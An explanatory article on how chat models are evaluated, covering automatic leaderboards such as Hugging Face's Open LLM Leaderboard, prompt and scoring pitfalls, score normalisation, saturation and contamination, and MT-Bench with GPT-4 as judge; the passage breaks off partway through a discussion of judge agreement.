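# How to evaluate chat models: automatic leaderboards, expert human ratings, MT-Bench and public chatbot arenas

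## What the four kinds of evaluation are and what they are for

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model that answers questions and carries out requests in conversation. Evaluating chat models means comparing them by a set procedure, so that buyers, developers and outside observers can tell which is better, and at what. Four procedures are widely used: a program marks answers to test questions, trained people rate answers, a second language model grades them, or members of the public vote between two answers on an open website. The way developers train chat models creates a difficulty for all four.

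### Instruction tuning

A language model first learns to predict how text, such as a web page, continues. A model with only this training, called a base model, makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. In *Lecture 12* of a 2026 course on training chat models, Nathan Lambert recalls that testers used to put three to eight or more solved examples before each test question so that the base model would continue the pattern.

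Instruction tuning is further training that removes the need for this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned its model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

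Conventional tests barely detect a change of this kind. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on only about 3,000 conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. Its average grade for open-ended conversation, given by GPT-4 on a 10-point scale, rose from 2.74 to 5.95. They also asked a larger base model and a tuned version of it a multiple-choice question about what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both correctly answered that the money supply increases. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, the base model repeated the phrase about the money supply three times, while the tuned model discussed interest rates, inflation and jobs.

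### Why open-ended answers are hard to mark

A program can check whether a multiple-choice answer is right, but most requests to a chat model have no single right answer. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants an idea for the weekend. If the reference answer suggests sports and the model suggests dinner with friends, a program that counts shared words will give the model a very low score even though its suggestion is good.

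Ratings also depend on taste. When asked how to get the smell out of gym shoes, one model in one study gave two sentences about detergent and deodorizer, while another gave a long list that included baking soda and a night in the freezer. Some readers prefer the list and others the shorter answer. An answer can also be true but unhelpful. One response to "How do you make a good campfire?" was only that the wood, the size and the location matter. Raters therefore have to judge correctness, usefulness and style together, and people weigh these differently.

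Requests like these made up most of the early real use. Ouyang and colleagues sorted prompts submitted by OpenAI's customers and found that about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification and question answering, the tasks that programs grade best. The mix has surely shifted since then, if only because of coding, but a test of short factual answers still leaves out much of what people ask for.

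### The four kinds

An automatic leaderboard publicly ranks models by their scores on tests that a program can mark. These tests use questions with known answers or tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that must pass a set of trials. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, was the best-known early example for chat models.

In expert human evaluation, the organisers recruit, instruct and check the raters, who work through a controlled set of prompts and rate each answer or choose between two. These "experts" range from doctors judging medical advice to screened crowd-workers following carefully written rules.

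MT-Bench, from 2023, is a fixed set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. A strong language model, called the model judge, grades the answers. Later tests of this kind also use fixed questions and a model judge but differ in other ways. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, for instance, used single-turn requests and had the judge compare each answer with one from an older reference model.

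An arena is a public site where visitors write their own prompts, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The original, Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Its organisers turn the votes into a Bradley–Terry score for each model, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other.

Researchers rely heavily on the first kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% at least partly used exact matching against a known answer. Only 17.1% used a model judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. The differences shown in the table explain much of this imbalance.

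| | Automatic leaderboard | Expert human evaluation | MT-Bench and its successors | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | Researchers, often from exams or older datasets | The organisers, or users whose prompts they sample | The designers of the test | Any visitor |
| Who judges | A program | Recruited and checked people | A strong language model | The visitor who wrote the prompt |
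| What comes out | Percentage correct | Ratings by criterion, or a win rate | A score out of 10, or a win rate | A Bradley–Terry score and a rank |
| Cost | Computing only: small for multiple choice, over $100,000 for a full suite of long agent tasks (Lambert) | High: $0.76 per answer for two crowd-worker ratings (Zhang and colleagues), more for specialists | Low: fees for the judge model | Voters work free, but the site must supply answers and attract a crowd |
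| Speed | Minutes to hours, longer for agent tasks | Days to weeks | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks, until enough votes arrive |
| How easily the result can be repeated | Easily, with the same prompts and settings | With effort: same instructions and similar people | Easily, while the same judge model stays available | Poorly: prompts, voters and rival models keep changing |

MT-Bench yields 160 answers per model (80 questions, two turns each). At $0.76 an answer, human ratings for one model would cost about $122. AlpacaFarm (2023) describes model judges that cost one forty-fifth as much as crowd-workers, which would reduce the total to less than $3. This comparison is rough because the two prices come from different studies, but a developer who wants to compare fifty versions of a model in a month would still save a lot of money by using model judges.

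### Pairwise comparison, absolute rating and win rate

Human and model judges can evaluate answers by pairwise comparison or absolute rating. In a pairwise comparison, they choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. In an absolute rating, they judge a single answer against a standard, for example by scoring it from 1 to 10.

Comparison is good at picking up small differences that a judge may miss when scoring answers separately. It takes much more work as the number of models grows, since ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. It also doesn't show how good either answer is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4's arena rating of 1162 in early 2024, which showed how it ranked against other models but not whether it made things up 1% of the time or 50%. Absolute ratings directly address how good an answer is, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they probably shift more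 than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

Evaluators usually summarize comparisons with a win rate, the share that a model wins. Suppose raters compare models A and B on 200 prompts, prefer A on 90, prefer B on 70 and call 40 a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, A's win rate is (90 + 20) / 200, or 55%. Leaving the ties out gives 90 / 160, or 56%. The treatment of ties matters more when they are common, so a published win rate needs a note on how they were counted.

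A win rate also needs a note on the opponents, because an average over weak ones can hide the difference between the two models a reader wants to compare. On MT-Bench's coding questions, GPT-4 won 56.3% of its comparisons against a field of other models and GPT-3.5 won 55.0%, but Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4 significantly better when the two were compared directly.

### Rank correlation

We can check whether two evaluations agree by comparing how they rank the same models. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement as a single number, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For *n* models without ties it is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that built Chatbot Arena, lists three results side by side, and its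 top four rows make a convenient example.

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena rating | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.99 (1st) | 1227 (1st) | 86.4 (1st) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.94 (2nd) | 1130 (4th) | 70.0 (3rd) |
| Claude-v1 | 7.90 (3rd) | 1178 (2nd) | 75.6 (2nd) |
| Claude-instant-v1 | 7.85 (4th) | 1156 (3rd) | 61.3 (4th) |

The four models' ranks on MT-Bench and in the arena differ by 0, 2, 1 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The correlation between MMLU and the arena is 0.8. Among these four models, the multiple-choice test therefore matched the public's votes better than the conversation test did. But with so few models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to lower a perfect correlation of 1 to 0.8.

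Across all twenty models in the table that had both an MT-Bench score and an arena rating, the correlation between the two rises to 0.97. It rises because the longer list includes some very weak models, which any sensible method will put at the bottom. A high correlation over a wide range of models is therefore no evidence that two methods agree about the best ones, which are usually the ones readers want to know about.

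### Reliability and validity

An evaluation is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Reliability is easier to check, because that only requires repeating the test.

Scores change when an evaluation is repeated. Over three runs of 14 models during the development of the Olmo 3 model, Lambert reports a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU, but 1.48 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. He treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announced scores as noise. Scores from model judges also vary. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, researchers had one judge score the same 200 answers per task ten times. The uncertainty was small compared with the gap between good and bad models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so they advise reading the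 ranking as broad tiers.

Human raters are no more consistent. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Averaging helps a good deal. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings of single answers correlated at 0.56 and 0.66 with those of two groups of human raters, while its averages over whole sets of prompts correlated at 0.90 and 0.85. Yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

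Repeating a test does not reduce every kind of error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) separates measurement error, which comes from temporary circumstances (in a human test, a tired participant), from item-specific error, such as a confusingly worded question. Averaging over runs reduces measurement error, but item-specific error recurs in every run, so a test full of badly worded questions can still give very consistent results.

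An evaluation can thus be reliable without being valid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare this to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested seven model judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When an edit changed only the wording, the judges kept their verdict about 95% of the time, which looks like high reliability. When a small edit changed how far the claim went, so that the verdict should have changed, it did so only 32% of the time. The experiment covered scientific claims, not chat in general, but few people who use a model judge think to check whether its verdict changes when it should.

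Automatic tests have a similar problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used rank correlation to see which tests ranked the models similarly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. When a company reports a good BBQ accuracy score as evidence of fairness, the score may instead reflect how well its model reasons.

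### Two purposes

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a measure that is valid enough in one context may not be in another, so its validity needs to be checked again for each new use. For chat models, two uses matter most.

One use of evaluation is choosing a model for a consumer product. A team building a cooking assistant, for example, has a few candidates, a budget and a particular public. General ability is of little use to the team if the recipes are wrong, so it needs to know which candidate will best serve those users on cooking tasks, and whether any of them is good enough to release.

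The other is tracking the best models. Researchers, journalists and officials want to know which models lead, by how much, and how fast the field is moving. They need broad coverage, quick results for new models, and scores that stay comparable over time. They care little about how a model does with one company's customers.

Lambert (2024) made a similar distinction in *ChatBotArena*. He thought the arena was valuable to companies whose product is chat, since they can run trials only on their own models and the arena shows how those models compare with competitors'. For most other people, he thought, the site was a form of entertainment and market analysis.

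### The methods of 2023 and Lambert's objection

The public tools for both purposes appeared within a few months of each other in 2023. After the success of ChatGPT, developers were releasing new open models every week, and nobody had a good way to compare them. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced the voting site on 3 May, with nine models and 4,700 votes from its first week. MT-Bench joined the site's leaderboard in June, and the Open LLM Leaderboard and AlpacaEval appeared in the same period. The arena nearly closed soon afterwards for lack of support, according to one of its founders, but by 2025 it had evaluated more than 400 models (LMArena, *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)*, 2025).

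In *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs*, a 2023 piece for his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert doubted that any of these evaluations was enough for a business. His criticism included his own team's work, since he was then at Hugging Face on the team behind the Open LLM Leaderboard. That leaderboard consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions, and its results were sensitive to the wording placed before each one. The arena tested open conversation, but its users were self-selected and probably technical, and they asked about code and trivia. He also suspected that many of their votes only separated a good answer from a bad one, which does little to help compare two good models. Replacing the voters with GPT-4 introduced its stylistic preferences, which might not match those of the customers.

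Some of this was informed guesswork, as he acknowledged, but his main point does not depend on it. A company wants to know whether its customers get their task done, and neither a knowledge test nor a contest between two anonymous answers measures that. The problem remains with newer models. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, Lambert found the differences in their headline scores tiny and no help in deciding which to use.

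As a remedy, he proposed in 2023 that companies write a few hundred new prompts for each task they cared about, keep them private, and have people compare the answers in random order, with some control over who those people were. Companies would use leaderboards to find a model of roughly the right quality. They would make the final decision using A/B tests, which randomly give each of a product's users one version or the other.

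## Running and reading an automatic leaderboard

Even a company that uses a leaderboard only to draw up a shortlist needs to know how the scores are produced. The people who run the leaderboard choose the tests, fix the wording of the prompt, decide how many solved examples to include in it, collect the model's answers, mark them, convert the marks to a common scale and average them. The choices made at each step can change a score by several points, and sometimes by much more.

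The Open LLM Leaderboard is a useful example because Hugging Face published accounts of what went wrong with it. A team at the company started it after finding it nearly impossible to compare other developers' models. Developers announced scores without the code behind them, usually using whatever prompts and settings suited their model best. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes how, from 2023, the team gave the open models that people submitted the same questions in the same order. The team ran the tests on the company's computing cluster when it was otherwise idle, using the Evaluation Harness, a free testing program from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI.

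### Choosing the tests

The leaderboard started with four multiple-choice tests: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking the sentence that comes next), TruthfulQA (questions people may get wrong because of common false beliefs) and MMLU. In late 2023 Hugging Face added three more tests: Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), GSM8K (school math problems) and DROP (counting or sorting facts from a paragraph).

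By 2024, models had reached the human baseline on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, some developers had trained on material from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and researchers had found mistakes in MMLU's answer key. Hugging Face therefore replaced the whole set with six harder tests in June 2024.

| Test | What the model has to do | Form of the answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer knowledge questions, more of which need reasoning than in MMLU | Usually a choice of ten | About 10% |
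| GPQA | Answer questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to defeat laypeople | A choice of four | 25% |
| MuSR | Solve murder mysteries, object-placement puzzles and team-allocation problems of about 1,000 words | A choice of two, five or three | 50%, 20% or 33% |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from a collection of school competitions | Written out | 0% |
| IFEval | Obey explicit instructions about form | Written out | 0% |
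| BIG-Bench Hard | Do 23 tasks, from logic and arithmetic to spotting sarcasm | Varies by task | Varies by task |

Anyone choosing tests for their own purposes should read some of the questions first. Hugging Face's late-2025 guide *What is model evaluation about?* recommends going through 50 random ones by hand, because even standard tests contain unclear questions and wrong answers. MMLU, for instance, has questions that refer to missing diagrams.

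The guide also treats 100 questions as the usual minimum, but that is enough to detect only large differences between models. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. Two models scoring near that level would have to differ by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 1,324 questions, the size of the leaderboard's MATH test, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the necessary gap to about 3.5. Comparing the two models question by question can reduce the necessary gap further.

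### Fixing the prompt and the worked examples

The evaluator next has to decide what text to put around each question. Small changes that don't affect the meaning, such as labelling the options "A", "A." or "(A)", can move a model's score by several points. In the Hugging Face team's experiments on parts of MMLU, equivalent prompts changed the same model's score by up to 7 points. A 3-point gap between two models may therefore depend on which one happens to suit the chosen format.

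Chat models also need a chat template, the fixed layout used in their tuning, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. If an evaluator sends the question without those markers, the text no longer resembles the tuning data, and the model's score can drop sharply. The Open LLM Leaderboard did not support chat templates until its 2024 version, so its earlier scores for chat models need extra caution. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the evaluator also has to allow enough length for the model to finish and then remove the working before marking.

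Evaluators normally run MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt. The number, choice and order of these examples all affect the score. With a chat model, the evaluator must also decide whether to present them as earlier turns of a conversation or inside a single message. A published score is hard to interpret without these details, so a careful report should at least state the number of examples and whether the chat template was used, as in "72% on MMLU, five examples, chat template on".

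### Reading probabilities or generated text

An evaluator can either let the model write its answer or take whichever permitted answer the model assigns the highest probability. A dispute in 2023 showed how much this choice can affect a model's score.

Meta's model LLaMA-65B had scored far lower on the leaderboard's version of MMLU than in Meta's own paper, and lower than a newer model, Falcon-40B. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy publicly doubted the ranking, and another researcher, Yao Fu, reran the test and found LLaMA ahead, according to Analytics India Magazine. To find the cause, the leaderboard's staff ran MMLU with three different programs and published the results in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

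The prompts differed only slightly. The Harness left out an opening line that named the subject and added the word "Choices". The larger difference was in how each program obtained an answer:

- **The original program**, from the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU, compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. A model could score a point even if it would have preferred to write something else entirely. In Hugging Face's illustration, the model's most probable next word was "Zygote", but it still got the point because the right letter was the most probable of the four.
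- **HELM**, from Stanford, looked at what the model would actually write, so "Zygote" counted as a wrong answer.
- **The Harness** compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness, January 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
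| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B lost 15 points under the Harness and fell from well above Falcon-40B to below it. GPT-NeoX-20B, the weakest model in the table, gained 7 points, so the Harness did not simply lower every score. The gap between LLaMA-65B and GPT-NeoX-20B shrank from about 38 points to about 16.

Length also matters when comparing whole answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose one option has two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and another has four, each with probability 0.6. The short option has a total probability of 0.25 and the long one about 0.13, so the short one counts as the model's answer. If the evaluator averages over tokens instead, the long one does, and neither rule is obviously right.

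EleutherAI's contributors rewrote the Harness's version of MMLU to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model, which made the scores comparable with Meta's. But the original method helps weak models by restricting them to four letters when they would otherwise answer with something else, and it needs probabilities that many companies selling access to their models don't reveal. For tuned chat models, the later Hugging Face guide recommends scoring generated text, which is also closer to what a user sees.

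Even careful evaluators can get different scores for the same model. In Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which comes with every prompt and answer, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 56.6, compared with the 60.1 its developer had reported. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 58.4, compared with a reported 56.7. A reader comparing two models should take both scores from the same evaluator.

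### Marking the answers

When a model writes freely, a program has to find the answer in its text and decide whether it is right. DROP failed at this step. The Harness ended each answer at the first full stop, which cut 12.25 to 12. No model got a decimal answer right in the sample that staff examined. Some of the better models also lost marks for extra words, because after answering they imitated the layout of the examples and started a new question. Hugging Face's account, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, estimates that a repair would have meant rerunning more than half of the examples. Adding the three new tests had already taken eight years of processor time, so the company removed DROP.

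Staff noticed the fault because most models scored below 10 out of 100, including ones that did well elsewhere. This is a useful warning sign on any leaderboard. When strong models do badly on one test and weak ones don't, it makes sense to check the marking before judging the models.

The mathematics test had a similar problem. It required models to end with "Final answer is", followed by the answer and "I hope it is correct." In July 2024 the user invalid-access (2024) pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a strong model, had scored just 2.72%. The Llama 3.1 models had given correct answers but in the format of GSM8K, which they had apparently learned so thoroughly that they kept using it despite the examples in the prompt. Staff corrected how the program extracted answers, and the score rose to 31%. A staff member explained to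 MaziyarPanahi, in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, that the model's answers had not changed.

The marking program also turned out not to recognise 1/3 and 0.333333 as equal, and it missed answers that a model had put in a box, as mathematicians often do. For eight months, the mathematics scores had therefore depended partly on whether a model used the expected notation. In February 2025 the company re-marked all 3,751 models' answers with a better program. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), by Hugging Face, reports an average gain of 61 problems, or 4.66 points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, those of DeepSeek models almost tripled, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

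IFEval avoids much of this trouble by testing only instructions that a program can check. Suppose a prompt asks for a description of Lisbon in at least 100 words, without commas and with the word "tram" twice. A program can check all three instructions. If the answer has 120 words, uses "tram" twice and contains one comma, it satisfies two of them. Suppose a second prompt has a single instruction, to reply in a certain file format, and the model obeys. The model has then followed 3 of 4 instructions, or 75%, but passed 1 of 2 prompts, or 50%, because a prompt passes only if every instruction in it is followed. A reader comparing two IFEval scores needs to know which count each one uses.

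Clémentine Fourrier, who helped run the leaderboard, calls IFEval "unit tests for language" in *Panorama of LM evaluations* (2025), comparing it to the tests programmers use to check code. The method scores open text strictly without a model judge, and evaluators can easily write new prompts for it. But the program does not check the content, so a hundred words of nonsense about Lisbon would pass if they included the word "tram" twice and no commas.

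### Putting scores on a common scale

A score of 40% means more on a test with ten options than on one with four, because guessing alone gives 10% on the former and 25% on the latter. From 2024 the Open LLM Leaderboard corrected for this. The formula in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* is:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

Any score below chance counts as zero. On a four-option test, a raw score of 40% becomes 100 × (40 − 25) / 75 = 20. On a ten-option test, it becomes 100 × (40 − 10) / 90 = 33. When a test has parts with different numbers of options, the leaderboard normalises each part before averaging them. On MuSR, for example, 70% on the two-option part becomes 40, 40% on the five-option part becomes 25, and 60% on the three-option part becomes 40, which gives an average of 35.

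Normalising scores against chance can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 0% on a written test and 52% on a two-option test, while model B scores 10% and 40%. A leads on raw averages, 26 to 25. But guessing would score about 50% on the two-option test, so A's 52% normalises to 4 and B's 40% to 0. B then leads, 5 to 2, which makes sense because its 10% on the written test is the only score that shows much ability.

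The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the chance score. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic noted that only 83% of MMLU-Pro's questions have ten options, while the rest have between three and nine. Even if all the others had three, guessing would give 14% instead of 10%, and a raw score of 40% would normalise to 30 instead of 33. This hardly affects the order of models on that test, since the same formula applies to all of them.

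A more likely mistake is to confuse the two scales. A raw GPQA score of 60% appears on the 2024 leaderboard as 46.7, so a reader who compares 46.7 with the raw score in a company's announcement may think the model did worse in independent testing. The leaderboard's first version showed raw scores, as staff confirmed to Abulaphia in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*, so its scores aren't comparable with the 2024 version's either.

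A high average can hide a poor result on an individual benchmark. When the new version opened, Llama-3-70B-Instruct came second overall with 36.67, but its normalised GPQA score was only 4.92, compared with 19.67 for Meta's base model. The raw scores were about 29% and 40%, so the instruct model was close to guessing on hard science questions. Hugging Face wondered whether instruction tuning had damaged its knowledge, but a poor fit between the tuned model and the prompt could have had the same effect. Either way, a team choosing a model for scientific work would need the GPQA score rather than the average.

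### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. By February 2026 the leading models scored above 91% on MMLU and 94% or more on GSM8K, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026).

When a benchmark is saturated, the top models' scores cluster together, with gaps no larger than chance would produce. If two models score 94% and 95% on 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so you can't tell from this test which is better. Mistakes in the answer key also lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, that score is about 97%, and a model that scores 99% has probably memorised some of the errors.

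The usual response to saturation is a harder test, but it may not stay hard for long. Fourrier's slides from spring 2025 put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many fields, at about 10%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2%, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Results on harder tests are also more difficult to interpret, since few people can judge what success on such questions means or notice when a question is faulty. A test can also be too hard to be useful. In 2024 most open models scored near chance on GPQA, so it separated them about as poorly as a saturated test would have.

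### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on web text and many tests are online. It can also happen when someone carelessly or deliberately includes a test in the instruction-tuning data. In either case, the score rises without a matching rise in ability.

The clearest sign that a model has trained on a test's questions is a lower score on new questions of the same kind. To look for this drop, researchers wrote GSM1K, a set of about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, records the date of each problem, so evaluators can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training ended. The American mathematics competition AIME supplies new problems of similar difficulty every year.

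Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 old problems and 68% of 500 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the 12-point drop. But the new problems might be harder. To check, the evaluator can run a model whose training ended before either set appeared. If that model drops by 3 points, contamination may account for about 9 points of the first model's 12-point drop.

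Recent evidence suggests that contamination reaches even well-guarded tests. Access to GPQA's questions is restricted, yet the Hugging Face guide lists its most popular subset as showing contamination by late 2025. The guide also describes a milder problem that a search for copied questions would miss. It says developers now train a number of models so heavily on the formats of popular tests that the models do badly with any other format, as Llama 3.1 did. The number of points these problems add varies by model, so the old-against-new comparison has to be made for the model being evaluated.

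One remedy is to keep the questions private. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that the testing company Vals.AI does this for law and finance, and the data company Scale AI does it for languages, mathematics and coding. But outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes, and the questions may not stay private. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems by professional mathematicians, was supposed to be private, but OpenAI turned out to have had access to part of it. As a compromise, GAIA, a test for AI assistants, has public questions and private answers.

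Evaluators can also replace the questions regularly or generate new ones. GSM-Symbolic turns school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, so memorising one answer doesn't help with the next version. Refreshed tests make it harder to track progress over time, because a rise from 60% to 70% between two years means progress only if the questions stayed equally difficult. A fixed test avoids that problem but gives developers more time to learn it. Fresh questions are better for comparing current models.

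### Retirement, and the case for and against

Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025, after it had evaluated about 13,000 models by Fourrier's count. In the announcement, the company's burtenshaw gave no specific reason but welcomed the many specialised leaderboards that others had built, which seemed more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". The tests' age and the cost of running them probably contributed. The weaknesses of automatic tests listed in Fourrier's slides from that spring include contamination and the difficulty of capturing how people really use chat models and, later, reasoning models.

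The strongest complaint against such leaderboards is that they encourage people to train for the test. By 2024, several of the top entries were experimental blends of other models that few people used. Some had gone through more than 20 rounds of tuning and merging. Hugging Face responded with a hand-picked list of models worth attention. Reiter (2025), who researches language generation, makes the same complaint about large companies, accusing them of adjusting tests and rules to improve their scores. He adds that fixating on benchmarks leads people to undervalue abilities that are hard to measure.

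But a public test costs little per model, anyone can repeat it, and it scores an unknown developer's models the same way as Meta's. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* rejected a charge by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Hugging Face was misleading the whole open-source community. When the leaderboard closed, one commenter complained that small developers had lost the only place where they could compare their models with others on equal terms.

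Openness also makes faults easier to find. Outsiders spotted the LLaMA discrepancy, the 2.72% figure and the miscounted options because the leaderboard's scores and much of the underlying data were public. A company's private test may contain just as many faults, but outsiders can't check it for them.

Hugging Face now tries to keep this openness without running the tests itself. Under Community Evals, which it launched in February 2026, the makers of a test publish its exact settings, and anyone can submit a score for any model. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the site also keeps a history of changes. Developers can still hide results for their own models, and Hugging Face concedes that the system won't stop anyone from training on test questions. But readers can see who ran a test and how, which was missing from the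 announcements that prompted the first leaderboard.

### What automatic tests miss in a conversation

Most of these tests grade a single answer to a fully specified question. People using a chat model often start with a vague request and clarify it when the answer isn't what they meant. A good assistant asks what they mean when it matters, remembers limits they set several messages earlier, and admits mistakes without abandoning a correct answer just because the user objects. MMLU-Pro and GPQA scores don't measure any of this, or whether an explanation suits a beginner or is too long.

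Some newer tests involve a conversation. In TauBench, the model acts as an agent for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the model made the right changes to a database, such as moving a booking to the correct flight. This is much closer to real use, but the simulated customer makes the test expensive and sometimes causes errors. The method works only for tasks whose result a program can check, so it leaves out open-ended requests such as help with a difficult letter to a relative.

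## Scoring answers with MT-Bench and a model as judge

MT-Bench covers the open-ended requests that automatic tests leave out, with GPT-4 as its original judge.

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Zheng and colleagues wrote the questions by hand and gave each one a follow-up. In one writing question, the model has to write an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii that covers cultural experiences and sights. In the follow-up, it has to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

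The follow-up question can change a ranking. In results LMSYS published in June 2023, WizardLM-13B scored higher than Guanaco-33B on first answers, 7.12 to 6.88, but lower on second answers, 5.59 to 6.18, and lower overall.

### How the judge marks an answer

GPT-4 can rate a single answer or compare two. To rate an answer, GPT-4 is instructed to consider its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a score from 1 to 10. A model's MT-Bench score is the average of its 160 ratings. When comparing two answers, GPT-4 can also declare a tie.

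Scoring twenty models this way takes 3,200 ratings. Comparing every pair of models instead takes 30,400 verdicts, or 60,800 if the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders.

The judge also needs to see the whole conversation when it grades the answer to a follow-up question. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could lose track of earlier answers when they put the two turns in separate prompts. In one case, a user asked for five ideas for turning artworks into children's activities, then for a detailed plan of the second idea. One assistant correctly planned its own second idea, which was based on a Dalí painting. GPT-4 marked it down for not planning the other assistant's second idea, which was about the Mona Lisa.

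### Checking GPT-4 against people

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's judgments matched human ones. They collected answers from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose the better answer in each pair, which produced about 3,000 votes. The table shows how often two judges agreed on the first-turn answers.

| | Clear choices only | Ties included |
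|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |

The 85% figure, which became the standard argument for using model judges, covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. It excludes those in which the person or GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

A judge that usually sides with the majority will agree with people more often than they agree with one another, so GPT-4's higher agreement rate doesn't show that it was a better judge than the people. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. The majority's choice matched an individual's vote 90% of the time, which is about as high as any judge could have scored.

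Agreement also depended on how far apart the models were in quality, rising from about 70% when the two were similar to close to 100% when one was far better. Someone choosing between two good models can expect agreement nearer 70%.

When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points people had missed, or they may simply have been persuasive.

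Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the comparison with 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

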